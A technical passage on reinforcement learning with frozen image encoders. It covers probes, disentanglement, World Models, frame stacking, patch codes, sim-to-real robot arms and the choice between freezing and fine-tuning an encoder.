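Rebuilt images are harder to interpret when the scene is new to the encoder. When a cube had an unfamiliar colour, the decoder always rendered it in one of the training colours. That may not matter to a policy that only has to reach the cube. But Dittadi found that the new colour also corrupted the cube's rotation, which was very often wrong in the rebuilt image.

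### Changing one number at a time

With a decoder, the designer can also change one number in a code in small steps, keep the others fixed, and watch how the decoded picture changes. If the cube slides while everything else stays the same, that number represents the cube's position along one axis, but if the cube also turns and changes colour, the code mixes position, orientation and colour together.

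Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 β-VAEs, some on single images and some on pairs of images that differed in one of the seven facts. Many of the encoders trained on pairs separated all seven facts, but none trained on single images did. This fits the proof by Locatello and colleagues that separate images are not enough to identify the real factors.

The check tests only how the decoder responds to codes that the designer makes up, and some of those codes match no possible scene. In the best-separated models, the finger passed through the cube or the floor. The check also doesn't show what the encoder does with an unfamiliar image. Somebody has to look at the pictures too, and 240 encoders with ten numbers each produce 2,400 sequences. Numerical scores can replace this inspection if the designer knows the true facts. One of them, DCI, measures how far each number in the code helps to predict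 only one fact, and 29% of the encoders trained on pairs scored above 99%.

### Reading known facts with a probe

A probe needs no decoder, so it works with any encoder, provided that the designer has images with known facts, usually from a simulator. The simplest kind is a linear probe, ŷ = Wz + b, which adjusts only W and b. A common score on held-out images is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. The score has no lower limit, and *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that it can become hugely negative when a probe extrapolates. If the cube's position has a standard deviation of 2 cm and every prediction is 6 cm too far left, R² is 1 − 36/4 = −8, even though the predictions put the positions in exactly the right order.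 A very low score therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. The paper reports anything below −1 as −1. It also splits the data by whole episodes, which stops near-identical neighbouring frames from ending up in both the training and the test set.

A probe's results also depend on its type. A linear probe can miss information that a policy network could extract, and a very large probe may extract information that the policy network never would. Dittadi suggests that a probe's accuracy may predict a policy's success better when the probe and the policy network are similar. In the robot-finger experiments, the accuracy of a small neural network predicted how well policies performed with new colours, but the accuracy of boosted decision trees did not.

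Probes can also rely on shortcuts. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) examines how well a probe can predict success from the codes of frozen robot policies. Such a probe might score well just by detecting which task the robot is doing or how much time has passed, so the paper also compares matched cases, where those clues don't help.

Some environments provide no list of true facts to test an encoder against. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) instead trained linear probes to predict whether a frame brings a reward, or which action a fully trained agent would take. Across nine Atari games, encoders that did well on the reward probe also tended to give higher-scoring agents, and the probes needed up to 600 times less computation than reinforcement learning. With the reward probe, the designer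 uses rewards to choose the encoder but not to train it. This probe covers only immediate rewards, so an encoder could do well on it while omitting something that affects rewards much later, such as a key picked up long before the door comes into view.

### Running the probe on shifted images

An ordinary probe meets the same kind of images in testing as in training, so it gives little information about transfer. Dittadi and colleagues therefore changed the colour of the cube between the two. Of twelve possible colours, the encoder trained on eight. They then ran two kinds of test:

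- *New to the probe only.* The probe trains on some of the eight colours, for example four of them, and predicts the facts for cubes in the others. A high error means that the code for position or rotation changes with colour, so that a probe trained on red cubes misreads blue ones.
- *New to the probe and the encoder.* The probe trains on all eight colours and then receives cubes in the remaining four, or photographs of the real robot. Here the encoder itself may misread the scene.

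The score is the mean absolute error over every fact except colour, with each fact rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The cube's position varied over 22 cm along each axis, so a position error of 0.05 equals 1.1 cm.

Adding noise to the encoder's input during training made no difference when the colours were missing only from the probe's training data, but it helped a great deal when the encoder had not been trained on such images. The noise combined independent changes to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and an 8 by 8 grid of lighter and darker patches, with a standard deviation of 0.15, smoothly enlarged to cover the image and imitate uneven lighting. With this noise, the probe located the cube in real photographs to within an average of 5% of the range on each axis, although the encoder had been trained only on simulated images.

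This test is the most informative of those that need few resources, but it requires labelled images of the change, and the designer has to guess which change to prepare for. It also cannot detect a policy that relies on the wrong part of a good representation, as in the example of the fruit and the rooms.

### 240 encoders and 11,520 policies

A low probe error is only useful if it predicts how well a policy will do. To test whether it does, Träuble and colleagues trained 240 encoders to turn each robot-finger image into a code of ten numbers. Half were β-VAEs trained on single images, and the other half learned from pairs of images. They then froze the encoders and trained policies on the codes by reinforcement learning. For the reaching task, they trained 20 policies on each encoder, 4,800 in all. For pushing, which takes much longer to learn, they trained ten policies on each of 96 encoders.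 They then repeated both sets with a penalty on the weights in the policy's first layer, which brought the total to 11,520 policies.

The policy also received the finger's joint angles and speeds and, for pushing, the target position, so it needed the code only for the cube's position and rotation. During policy training, the cube had one of four colours, chosen at random for each episode. Nearly all the policies learned their task. The table lists what predicted the reward of the reaching policies in each test.

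| Test scene | Out of distribution for | What predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| The four colours from policy training | Neither | Reconstruction error; ordinary probe |
| Four other colours from encoder training | Policy | Reconstruction error; ordinary neural-network probe; reward in training; probe under the same shift |
| Four colours from neither training set | Policy and encoder | Probe on colours new to the encoder; probe on real photographs |
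| Red cube on the real robot | Policy and encoder | The same two probes; reward in simulation with colours new to the encoder; more weakly, reconstruction error |

When the colours were new to the encoder as well as the policy, the ordinary tests in simulation, including training reward, no longer predicted reward with those colours. Probe error under the same kind of shift did predict it, mainly because of the part that measured the cube's position and rotation. Results for pushing were similar, though generally weaker.

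The shifted probe adds less when the encoder has already seen the kind of input being tested. Once Träuble and colleagues controlled for ordinary probe accuracy, the shifted probe no longer predicted how much reward policies trained with the penalty earned in colours that were new to the policy but not to the encoder. In that case, the ordinary probe would have served as well and taken less work.

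Noise during encoder training again helped when the scene was new to the encoder, including on the real robot. The policies also worked surprisingly well with a sphere, although the encoders had trained only on cubes. When the sphere had a colour from policy training, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. When the colour was also new to the encoder, almost 70% of the policies did. Reaching requires only the object's position, however, so this is a fairly easy test of a new shape.

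On the real robot, Träuble and colleagues first tested 960 reaching policies with a red cube, without any further training. They then picked 50 policies whose encoders had low probe error on real photographs and tested them with green and blue cubes in four positions. About 80% of these policies brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube, an impressive result for policies trained entirely in simulation. However, Träuble and colleagues did not test a comparable group of unselected policies on the green and blue cubes, so the 80% figure does not show how much the selection helped. For pushing, the paper describes successful real-world episodes but gives no success rate.

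Every policy in the study used a frozen, pretrained encoder. The study had no end-to-end baseline with the same four colours and joint angles, so the results cannot show whether two-stage agents transfer better than end-to-end agents, or whether pretraining made these policies robust at all. The study does provide good evidence about how to choose among frozen encoders, at least among variational autoencoders used for this kind of task.

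### Whether disentangling predicts transfer

Disentangling did seem to help probes. When the encoder had seen the colours but the probe had not, Dittadi and colleagues found lower errors with more disentangled codes. The link was strong for boosted trees, which split on one number of the code at a time, and mild for neural networks. When the images were new to the encoder, the link was weak, and on real photographs it was almost absent.

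Some disentangling scores correlated weakly with the policy's reward in colours new only to the policy. But disentangled codes also tended to be more informative, meaning that an ordinary probe could read the facts from them more accurately. To separate the two effects, Träuble and colleagues predicted each encoder's reward from the results of the five encoders closest to it in probe accuracy, and subtracted this prediction. The remaining differences in reward did not correlate with disentangling. In colours new to the encoder, reward did not correlate with disentangling even before this adjustment.

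An ordinary policy network may not take advantage of a disentangled code, because nothing in its training encourages it to. The penalty on the first layer was meant to change that by discouraging the policy from using unnecessary numbers in the code. It improved transfer in general, but not more for disentangled codes than for others.

This is strong evidence against using a disentangling score to choose an encoder for a task like this one. It conflicts with the DARLA experiments, in which Higgins and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.6 between disentangling and transfer. It also doesn't cover cases like the fruit example, where the room predicts the reward perfectly during training and separation might matter most. The cube's colour was random in every episode, so it never predicted the right action and the policy could not earn more reward by relying on it. In the fruit example, a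 separated code would at least let a designer who knows about the problem delete the number for the room.

### Tests proposed in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly compare ready-made encoders for robot arms. Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile (2025), in *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap*, scored 23 encoders on over 50,000 simulated and real frames of a robot building a small table. One score measures how well a linear probe can predict the robot's action. The other compares the average code of the simulated images with that of the real ones:

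1 − ‖μ_real − μ_sim‖ / √d

where d is the length of the codes after rescaling to a common size. Both scores are necessary, because an encoder that gives every image the same code gets a perfect 1 on the second. Averages can also hide a failure. If simulated cubes on the left and right have codes of 0.2 and 0.8, while all real cubes have a code of 0.5, the averages match exactly, but the code no longer distinguishes left from right on the real robot. Yardi and colleagues did not check either score against the success of actual policies.

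*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders' scores on a probe with the success of policies that use them. The probe predicts everything the simulator records: the position, rotation, size and material of each object, the lighting, and the robot's pose. Across nine encoders, the correlation between probe score and policy success averaged 0.75 over four simulated settings. The best of six alternative predictors, training policies on only five demonstrations per task, reached 0.35. The probe score also predicted success on a real robot arm in a small test with five encoders and two tasks.

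One alternative measure was how well an encoder separates objects from their background. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) had found that this predicted how well vision transformers, one type of encoder, coped with visual changes. Dong and colleagues found a clear positive correlation (0.53) in only one of their four settings, a set of kitchens where the test scenes differ considerably from the training scenes. The measure may therefore be more useful for predicting transfer than success in general.

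The figure of 0.75 should be treated with caution for two reasons. The probe is given a box around each object, whereas a policy has to find the object itself. The sample is also small. With nine encoders, a correlation of 0.69, the lowest of the four, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.93, by a standard approximation.

*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of 20 encoders on 24 tasks for two-armed robots, gave less encouraging results. Its best probe receives two frames and predicts the movement that the robot was told to make between them. Among the vision encoders, the probe's error had a rank correlation of −0.75 with success on one set of tasks, but only −0.47 on the other, where a single policy had to learn all twelve tasks. For a probe of object position, the correlation was −0.54, and it weakened to −0.05 when the comparison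 included encoders from vision-language models. Published scores on standard vision tests did not reliably predict success either. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 at labelling the pixels of photographs, but policies that used it succeeded less often at every matched size.

The form of the code given to the policy can matter as much as the choice of encoder. DINOv2 did worst overall in the comparison by Yardi and colleagues, who used one list of numbers per image. It came third of 20 on the kitchen tasks in *HIVE-Bench*, where the policy received a separate code for each patch. When Liang and colleagues averaged those patch codes into one, its success rate fell from 32% to 10%. A probe should therefore test the code in the form that the policy will receive.

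The policies in both comparisons learned from demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to policies that learn from reward. The same caution applies to *Sensorimotor Alignment*, which needs no probe and tests whether scenes with similar codes call for similar movements.

### Choosing among three encoders

Suppose a designer has three encoders for the robot finger and plans to train a reaching policy in simulation with four cube colours. The finished agent will have to reach for cubes in colours that neither the encoder nor the policy was trained on. All the scores below are invented, and lower is better for each. Apart from the reconstruction error, they are average errors on the scale from 0 to 1.

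| Invented score | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, familiar colours | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Cube position, familiar colours | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cube position, colours new to the probe only | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Cube position, colours new to probe and encoder | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Cube rotation, colours new to probe and encoder | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
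| Joint angles, colours new to probe and encoder | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Average of all six facts, colours new to probe and encoder | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Encoder A rebuilds images best and has the lowest ordinary probe error. It would be a sensible choice if the agent would only meet colours from the encoder's training set. But in colours new to the encoder, its position error is 0.20, or 4.4 cm. Always guessing the middle of the range would give an error of about 0.25, so the code is of little use there.

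Encoder C has the best average in the new colours because it encodes the joint angles well, but the policy already receives those from the robot's sensors. C's error for the cube's position is 2.6 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for encoder B, so B is the better choice. The choice would be harder if the robot had no joint sensors, because B encodes the joint angles badly.

Dittadi suggests using this kind of selection to reduce the number of policies to train. With 20 policies per encoder, as in the reaching experiments, choosing B alone means training 20 policies instead of 60. Training a few policies on C as well would take little extra compute and would be a useful check, because a probe can rank two encoders in the wrong order. In *HIVE-Bench*, a shortlist of the five encoders with the lowest movement-probe error came within half a percentage point of the best success rate on one set of tasks,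 but did worse than a random shortlist on the other. The designer should also keep some of the new colours out of the probe tests and use them only to test the finished policies. Otherwise, the agent will look more robust than it is, because its encoder was selected using the same colours.

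## Training the policy on a fixed encoder

Once the designer has frozen the encoder, the second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the policy receives the encoder's code instead of the image. The designer can also give the policy other inputs, such as earlier codes or the robot's joint angles. The choice of inputs can greatly affect performance. One well-known driving agent's score rose from 632 to 906 points with the same encoder when its designers changed what the policy received.

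### Driving from 32 numbers

That agent comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It plays CarRacing, a game in which a car drives around a randomly generated track, seen from above. The agent earns points for each piece of track it reaches and loses a small amount every frame. Solving the game requires an average of 900 points over 100 tracks, which allows very few driving mistakes.

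Training had four steps:

1. A program taking random actions drove for 10,000 episodes and recorded the images and actions.
2. A variational autoencoder learned to compress each image, 64 by 64 pixels in colour, from 12,288 numbers to a code z of 32.
3. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, learned to predict the next code. Its inputs were the current code, the action and its own memory h, a list of 256 numbers.
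4. The policy learned to drive from z and h.

Only the fourth step used the reward. The policy was linear:

a = W·[z, h] + b

Each of the three actions (steering, accelerating and braking) is a weighted sum of 288 numbers plus an offset. The policy therefore has 3 × 288 + 3 = 867 adjustable parameters, compared with more than four million in the autoencoder.

The policy had so few weights that Ha and Schmidhuber could train it without gradients. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws many sets of weights at random, tests each set on the driving task, and shifts the next draw towards the sets that scored best. It needs only the total score of each episode, so it avoids the problem of working out which action led to which reward. But it works only for up to a few thousand weights, so it could not have trained the encoder.

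Each generation had 64 policies, and each policy drove 16 tracks. After 1,800 generations, the best policy averaged just over 900 points across 1,024 new tracks. Training the policies took more than 1.8 million episodes, compared with 10,000 for the encoder, so even a tiny policy can still take a lot of experience to train.

The car drove well even though the autoencoder's code was far from perfect. The autoencoder failed to reconstruct some road tiles that matter for the task, while in a second game it reproduced the brick pattern on the walls in detail.

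### What a single frame leaves out

Ha and Schmidhuber also trained policies without the recurrent network. The number after each ± is the spread of scores across 100 tracks.

| Input | Policy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| z | Linear, 99 weights | 632 ± 251 |
| z | One hidden layer, 1,443 weights | 788 ± 141 |
| z and h | Linear, 867 weights | 906 ± 21 |

When the linear policy received only the encoder's output z, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding the recurrent model's hidden state h improved the driving. Ha and Schmidhuber credit the improvement to prediction, since h contains information about what is likely to come next.

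In the blog post *Reproducing "World Models"*, Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018) compared an agent that used a trained recurrent network with one whose recurrent network kept its random starting weights. The agent scored 870 ± 120 with the untrained network and 860 ± 120 with the trained one. A random network has not learned to predict anything, but its memory still depends on earlier codes, so it holds some information about how the scene has been moving. The code of a single frame doesn't include the car's speed, and Tallec and colleagues conclude that the recurrent network supplies this missing information.

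Memory probably does help, although comparing 906 with 632 exaggerates the effect. The linear policy on z, which scored 632, has no information about motion and can combine the numbers in z only as a weighted sum. Adding a recurrent network fixes both problems, even when its weights are random, and the policy with a trained one scored 906. Adding a hidden layer instead fixes only the second problem, yet it raised the score to 788, which closes 156 points of the 274-point gap. The remaining gap between 788 and 906 is therefore a better estimate of what memory adds.

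The trained predictor could also replace the game during training. In a task based on Doom, where the agent must dodge fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the policy entirely on predicted codes instead of images. With almost no randomness in the predictor, the monsters in the predicted game never fired. The policy trained there survived 2,086 time steps in the predicted game but only 193 in the real one, slightly fewer than with random actions. A policy trained with more randomness survived 918 steps in the predicted game and 1,092 in the real one.

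### The same driver without a first stage

Risi and Stanley (2019), in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, asked whether the car needed separate training stages. They kept the architecture and trained all of it on the game's score with a genetic algorithm. Each generation contained 200 networks. The better half survived and produced offspring with small random changes to their weights. The training did not reward the encoder for rebuilding images or the recurrent network for predicting codes.

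After 1,200 generations, the best network scored 903 ± 72, almost the same average as the two-stage agent but less consistent. Based on the paper's settings, this took roughly 300,000 training episodes, about a sixth as many as the policy stage of World Models. The two used different algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the first stage, but it does not support the idea that a separate encoder reduces the amount of experience needed in this game.

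World Models looked much better than end-to-end learning in its own comparison, where earlier deep reinforcement learning agents scored between 343 and 652. The best entry on the game's public leaderboard had already reached 838. Risi and Stanley list a later end-to-end agent, a deep Q-network with a technique against overfitting, at 893 ± 41. Most of the original advantage therefore seems to have come from comparing against weak agents.

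In another experiment, Risi and Stanley evolved only the 867 policy weights and left the encoder and the recurrent network random. This agent failed to learn to drive. Tallec and colleagues got good results from a random recurrent network on top of a trained encoder, so the encoder appears to be the part that needs training, whatever the method.

The evolved encoder also gave similar codes to scenes that called for the same action, such as a sharp right turn, which one would not expect of an autoencoder. This should make the policy easier to learn, but it makes the code specific to this task.

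Milano and Nolfi compared several kinds of learned features with learning a policy directly from observations, on simulated walking robots and a small racing car. Their agents received 22 to 30 sensor readings instead of images, so there was little to compress, and the features had 50 numbers, more than the input. The feature networks first trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions. One was an autoencoder, another added a recurrent predictor as in World Models, and two others compressed the last five observations into one list.

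On the first walking task, all the learned features beat direct learning, as long as the feature networks kept training on new observations while the policy learned. Features fixed after the random episodes did significantly worse than those that kept training, probably because a robot that can walk gets very different observations from one that twitches at random. The fixed networks' errors rose considerably as the policies improved.

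The best features came from a network that only had to reproduce the last five observations. It beat a similar network that also predicted the next observation, which fits the finding of Tallec and colleagues that memory matters more than prediction. This method beat direct learning on two of the other three tasks and made no significant difference on the third.

### One frame or several

*Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested how much motion information helps agents trained on the true state of a simulated body instead of images. Across five control tasks, agents given positions and velocities learned quickly, while those given only positions learned much worse policies and often failed entirely. When the position-only agents also received the differences between successive positions, they nearly matched the agents given velocities on most tasks.

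Simply listing the last four positions worked much less well, although it contains the same information. A network can compute a velocity from two positions by subtracting them, but it has to learn to do so from scarce rewards. For images, Shang and colleagues therefore encode each frame separately and give the policy both the codes and their differences:

δₜ = zₜ − zₜ₋₁

After a million steps, this raised the score on a pendulum task to 809, from 520 for an agent whose encoder received several frames at once. On a running task, it lowered the score from 628 to 556. These encoders learned together with the policy, so the gains might differ with a frozen encoder.

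The alternative is to stack several frames into one observation before encoding. *CURL* (2020), which trains an encoder by contrastive learning alongside the policy, found that encoding frames separately was enough for reaching a target and catching a ball in a cup, but stacking them worked better in most other tasks, including walking and running. With a frozen encoder, the designer has to choose between the two before the first stage, because an encoder trained on single frames cannot process a stack.

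Stacking frames can also make the code harder to interpret. In *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, an encoder given three frames at once produced a less disentangled code than one given single frames. Many of the numbers in the three-frame code affected two or more aspects of the walking body.

Ready-made image encoders accept only one picture at a time, and the differences between successive codes may not reveal motion. *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) plots the codes for images of a robot arm picking up a cube. The images of the arm moving down and moving up differ only in a few pixels around the cube, so their codes are almost the same even though the arm must move in opposite directions. While the gripper closes, the difference between successive codes is often close to zero.

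Their remedy adds sines and cosines of the step number to the policy's input, so that the policy can tell how much time has passed. Across 14 frozen encoders and ten simulated tasks, this worked better on average than using differences between the encoder's codes. The policies learned from demonstrations that followed a similar schedule, so the step number usually matched the stage of the task. If the robot dropped the cube halfway and had to start again, the step number would indicate the wrong stage.

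### One summary code or a grid of patches

When the encoder is a vision transformer, the policy can receive the summary code, the average of the patch codes, or all the patch codes. *Patch Policy* (2026) compares these options using frozen encoders and policies that learn from demonstrations. The table gives results for one type of policy with WebSSL, an encoder trained on web images. The first two rows show the number of objects placed at their goals, and the third shows a success rate.

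| Task | Summary code | Average of patches | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks | 0.99 | 1.34 | 1.65 |
| Moving cubes | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.73 |
| Varied household-style tasks | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The grid makes a very large difference when the policy has to know where several objects are, but it has no effect in the third set of tasks. On a real arm, the grid raised success at inserting a cable with about 2 mm of tolerance from 60% to 70%, which is only two more successes in 20 trials. The gains on two other tasks were larger.

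Another test used a small trained network to reduce the number of patches from 256. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the score fell from 0.69 with all 256 patches to 0.52 with 64 and 0.48 with one. Most of the drop came from the reduction to 64, so even moderate compression may lower the score considerably while saving computation.

*Attention pooling* is a compromise. It produces a short output but lets training decide which patches count. A learned query q scores every patch, and the output is a weighted average:

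wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ wᵢ·vᵢ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are two learned linear transformations of patch i's code, and d is the number of entries in kᵢ. If the object fills one of 196 patches, plain averaging gives that patch a weight of 0.005. Attention gives it a weight of 0.67 if its scaled score q·kᵢ/√d is 6 higher than that of every other patch.

Tsagkas and colleagues found that attention pooling made policies more robust to lighting and textures they had not seen in training. The pooling weights are trained with the policy while the encoder stays frozen, so reward can change which patches the policy uses but not what their codes contain. The pooling layer can also learn a shortcut from reward, such as attending to the room instead of the fruit.

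### Storing codes

An agent with a frozen encoder can store codes instead of images, as in the ATC experiments. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, work out how many more experiences then fit in memory. Their agents train the encoder with the policy at first and freeze it early, but the calculation is the same for a two-stage agent:

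new capacity = C · P / (4·N·K·L)

C is the number of experiences that fit as images, P is the size of an observation in bytes, and L is the number of 4-byte values in the code. N is the number of separate encoders, and K is the number of altered copies stored for each image.

K, the number of altered copies encoded per image, matters because many agents learn better when training shifts or crops each image at random, which is impossible once the image has been discarded. Chen and colleagues found that storing the codes of four altered copies usually made up for this loss. In the control tasks, an observation takes 63,504 bytes and its ATC code has 1,568 numbers. Compared with storing images, memory holds ten times as many experiences with one encoded copy each and 2.5 times as many with four.

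Patch codes can take up more memory than the image, but storing them avoids having to encode the image again. A 224 by 224 colour image needs 150,528 bytes. The smallest DINOv3 vision transformer turns it into 196 codes of 384 numbers, which need 301,056 bytes at 4 bytes per number.

Short codes also make long sequences manageable. Ha and Schmidhuber point out in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of their World Models paper, that the recurrent network trains without images, so batches of whole 1,000-frame episodes fit on one graphics processor.

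### From simulation to a real arm

*One Phase Is Enough* combines many of these choices. In it, Marangola and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm by reinforcement learning in simulation and ran them on a real arm without further training.

At each step, the frozen DINOv3 encoder turns one image from a camera on the robot's wrist into 196 patch codes. Attention pooling reduces these to a few, and a small three-layer transformer, 64 numbers wide, chooses the action. The policy also receives up to 15 sensor readings, which give the angles and speeds of the robot's seven joints and the opening of the gripper. Small networks first convert the patch codes and sensor readings to the same width, so that the 75,264 visual numbers don't outweigh the sensor readings. Using a single image loses less information here than in CarRacing because the sensors measure the joint speeds, but the image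 still doesn't show how an object is moving.

The critic, which is needed only during training, receives the simulator's exact state. Friction, textures, lighting and camera position also vary during training, and about 27,000 photographs serve as backgrounds.

Marangola and colleagues froze the encoder partly so they could reuse its codes and keep it from specialising in simulated images. Computing gradients through it would also have taken up most of the training time. Because the frozen encoder kept the features it had learned from natural images, they could use fast, simple graphics instead of slow, realistic ones.

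The table compares their policies with ones trained by the teacher-and-student method.

| Task | Reward: simulation | Reward: real arm | Imitating a teacher: simulation | Imitating a teacher: real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 99.7% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 76.7% | 93.6% | 30.0% |
| Inserting a peg with 2 mm of clearance | 82.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 23.3% |

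Each real-arm figure comes from 20 or 30 trials of the method's best training run out of three, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The gap on the two harder tasks is still large. Both methods in the table used the same frozen encoder, so the result is evidence for learning from reward on top of the codes, but it is little evidence about whether freezing the encoder helped.

A second experiment shows that the choice of frozen encoder matters. Marangola and colleagues trained peg-insertion policies on seven encoders and tested the best three on the real arm. The small DINOv3 transformer succeeded in 82.2% of simulated trials and 66.7% of real ones. A larger DINOv3 network with a different architecture fell from 73.4% to 3.3%, and SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match images with text, fell from 73.2% to 10.0%. Freezing the encoder therefore does not guarantee transfer, and good results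 in simulation are not enough to tell which encoder will transfer.

Marangola and colleagues also report that DINOv3's summary code alone was not enough for precise manipulation. They give no figures, but the large differences in *Patch Policy* make the claim easy to believe.

### Encoder fault or policy fault

When a two-stage agent performs badly, the most useful check is to replace the encoder's output with the true state from the simulator and train the same policy again. If the policy still fails, a better encoder won't help, and the designer should look at the reward, the exploration or the learning algorithm. If it succeeds, the encoder's output is missing information the policy needs or presents it in a form the policy can't use.

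| Symptom | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The car wobbles or the arm overshoots | The code lacks motion | Train on the true state with velocities hidden. If the same behaviour appears, add earlier codes or their differences. |
| A probe can read the necessary facts, but the score stays low | The policy is too simple, or the learning algorithm is failing | Add a hidden layer. If the policy is linear, use a linear probe too. |
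| The score rises, then stalls in a new part of the environment | New images are out of distribution for the encoder | Compare the encoder's loss on recent images with its loss on held-out images from the first stage. |
| The robot stops or hesitates at the same point in every episode | Codes are too similar where actions should differ | Plot the codes along one successful episode and mark the actions. |
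| The agent ignores an object | The encoder omits it, or the policy doesn't use it | Probe for its position. If the probe succeeds, move the object and see whether the action changes. |
| The agent does well in a learned predictor and badly in the real game | The policy exploits the predictor's errors | Test regularly in the real game, and make the predictor more random. |
| The agent works in simulation and fails on the robot | Encoder, policy or simulated physics | Run a probe on labelled real images. If it is accurate, test the policy and the physics separately. |

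If the encoder has no decoder, the designer can train one afterwards without changing the encoder. Risi and Stanley did this with their evolved network. The decoder could rebuild the road from the evolved network's codes but not from the initial random network's, so the codes had gained information about the road during evolution.

A rising encoder loss can mean that the encoder is missing information the task needs, but an autoencoder's error also rises when an irrelevant background becomes more detailed. Testing whether a probe can predict the task-relevant information from the encoder's output can distinguish the two cases.

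Marangola and colleagues tried a label-free check for failures on a real robot. They recorded each policy's internal activity in simulation, fitted a probability distribution to it, and measured how likely the activity on the real arm was under that distribution. The policies trained on reward stayed closer to their simulated activity than the ones that imitated a teacher. The check can indicate that a policy is in unfamiliar conditions, but it measures activity after the policy has processed the codes. To find out whether the encoder is responsible, the designer would have to make the same comparison on the encoder's output.

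## Whether to freeze the encoder, fine-tune it or train it alongside the policy

Freezing the encoder determines, before policy training begins, what information about the scene the policy can get from it. Fine-tuning and joint training let this change as the policy learns. Joint training here includes agents whose encoder learns alongside the policy but only from a reward-free loss, such as the one Stooke and colleagues trained with ATC. Each option has won at least one published comparison, but the comparisons differ so much in their inputs, data and tests that the result of one is weak evidence about which option would win another.

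### The case for each option

People who freeze the encoder argue that varied images have already given it features useful well beyond one task, and that the reward from a single task can only narrow them. Marangola and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons in *One Phase Is Enough*, along with the savings in computation. Freezing also makes the encoder reusable, which Zhang, Satija and Pineau planned for. If the reward changes, they keep the encoder and retrain only the actor and critic. If the environment starts to respond differently to actions, they still keep the encoder and retrain the network that predicts the next code. The plan assumes that the old code contains everything the new task needs.

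The argument for fine-tuning is that general features lack detail. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* makes this argument for robot arms and concludes that pretraining helps only when the features then adapt to the task. DINOv2 learned mostly by matching crops of web photographs, which rarely requires detecting whether a gripper is 5 mm to the left of a handle. The right action depends on that offset, so a gradient from the policy can train the encoder to represent it.

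Another reason to train the encoder alongside the policy is that the images change as the policy improves. This is probably why fixed features did worse for Milano and Nolfi's walking robots. Yarats and colleagues tested the idea on images in 2019, using a β-VAE inside a reinforcement learning agent. They varied how often they updated the encoder while the policy learned, from never to every step, and more frequent updates gave better policies. The encoder that was never updated had been trained only on images available before the policy had learned anything, so the result is stronger evidence against freezing an encoder trained on a narrow set of images than against freezing one trained on a broad set.

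When Yarats and colleagues also used the reward gradient to update the β-VAE, training became unstable. They got it to work by using an autoencoder without random noise in its code and only the critic's part of the reward gradient.

### How a reward gradient can damage the encoder

At the start of policy training, the encoder is good and the policy is random. The random part then sends instructions to the good part. Suppose that the critic estimates the return R as a weighted sum of the code, V = w·z, and that its loss is ½(V − R)². The gradient that reaches the code is

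∂L/∂z = (V − R)·w

Suppose the code has two numbers, the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp, and only the position matters. The current code is (1, 0), the critic's random weights are (0.3, −0.5), and the true return is 1. The critic's estimate is 0.3, so the error is −0.7 and the gradient with respect to the code is (−0.21, 0.35). A training step raises the position number by 0.21 times the step size and lowers the brightness number by 0.35 times the step size. The irrelevant brightness number changes more because its random weight is larger in magnitude.

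Since all images share the encoder's weights, this update also changes the codes of scenes that are not in the current batch. If the agent hasn't yet reached the second room, it has no images of that room to counteract the change. When such changes erase what the encoder learned earlier, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

Fine-tuning an encoder with reinforcement learning has a difficulty that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, which is that the target changes during training. The critic first learns to predict the returns of a bad policy, then those of better ones. In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues suspect that if an encoder adapts strongly to the early returns, it may represent the later ones less well than if it hadn't.

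An encoder trained on reward can also learn a shortcut, such as relying on room colour in the fruit example. Higgins and colleagues tested for this with a fine-tuned variant of DARLA. Most of the comparisons below use the same kind of scene in training and testing, so they would not reveal this problem.

### Ways to limit the damage

The crudest remedy is a *stop-gradient*, which passes the encoder's output forward to the policy but blocks gradients from flowing back to the encoder. It can be applied to only some of the training signals, and Yarats and colleagues used one only for the actor.

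A *low learning rate* lets the gradient through but makes each step small:

φ ← φ − (η/100)·∂L/∂φ

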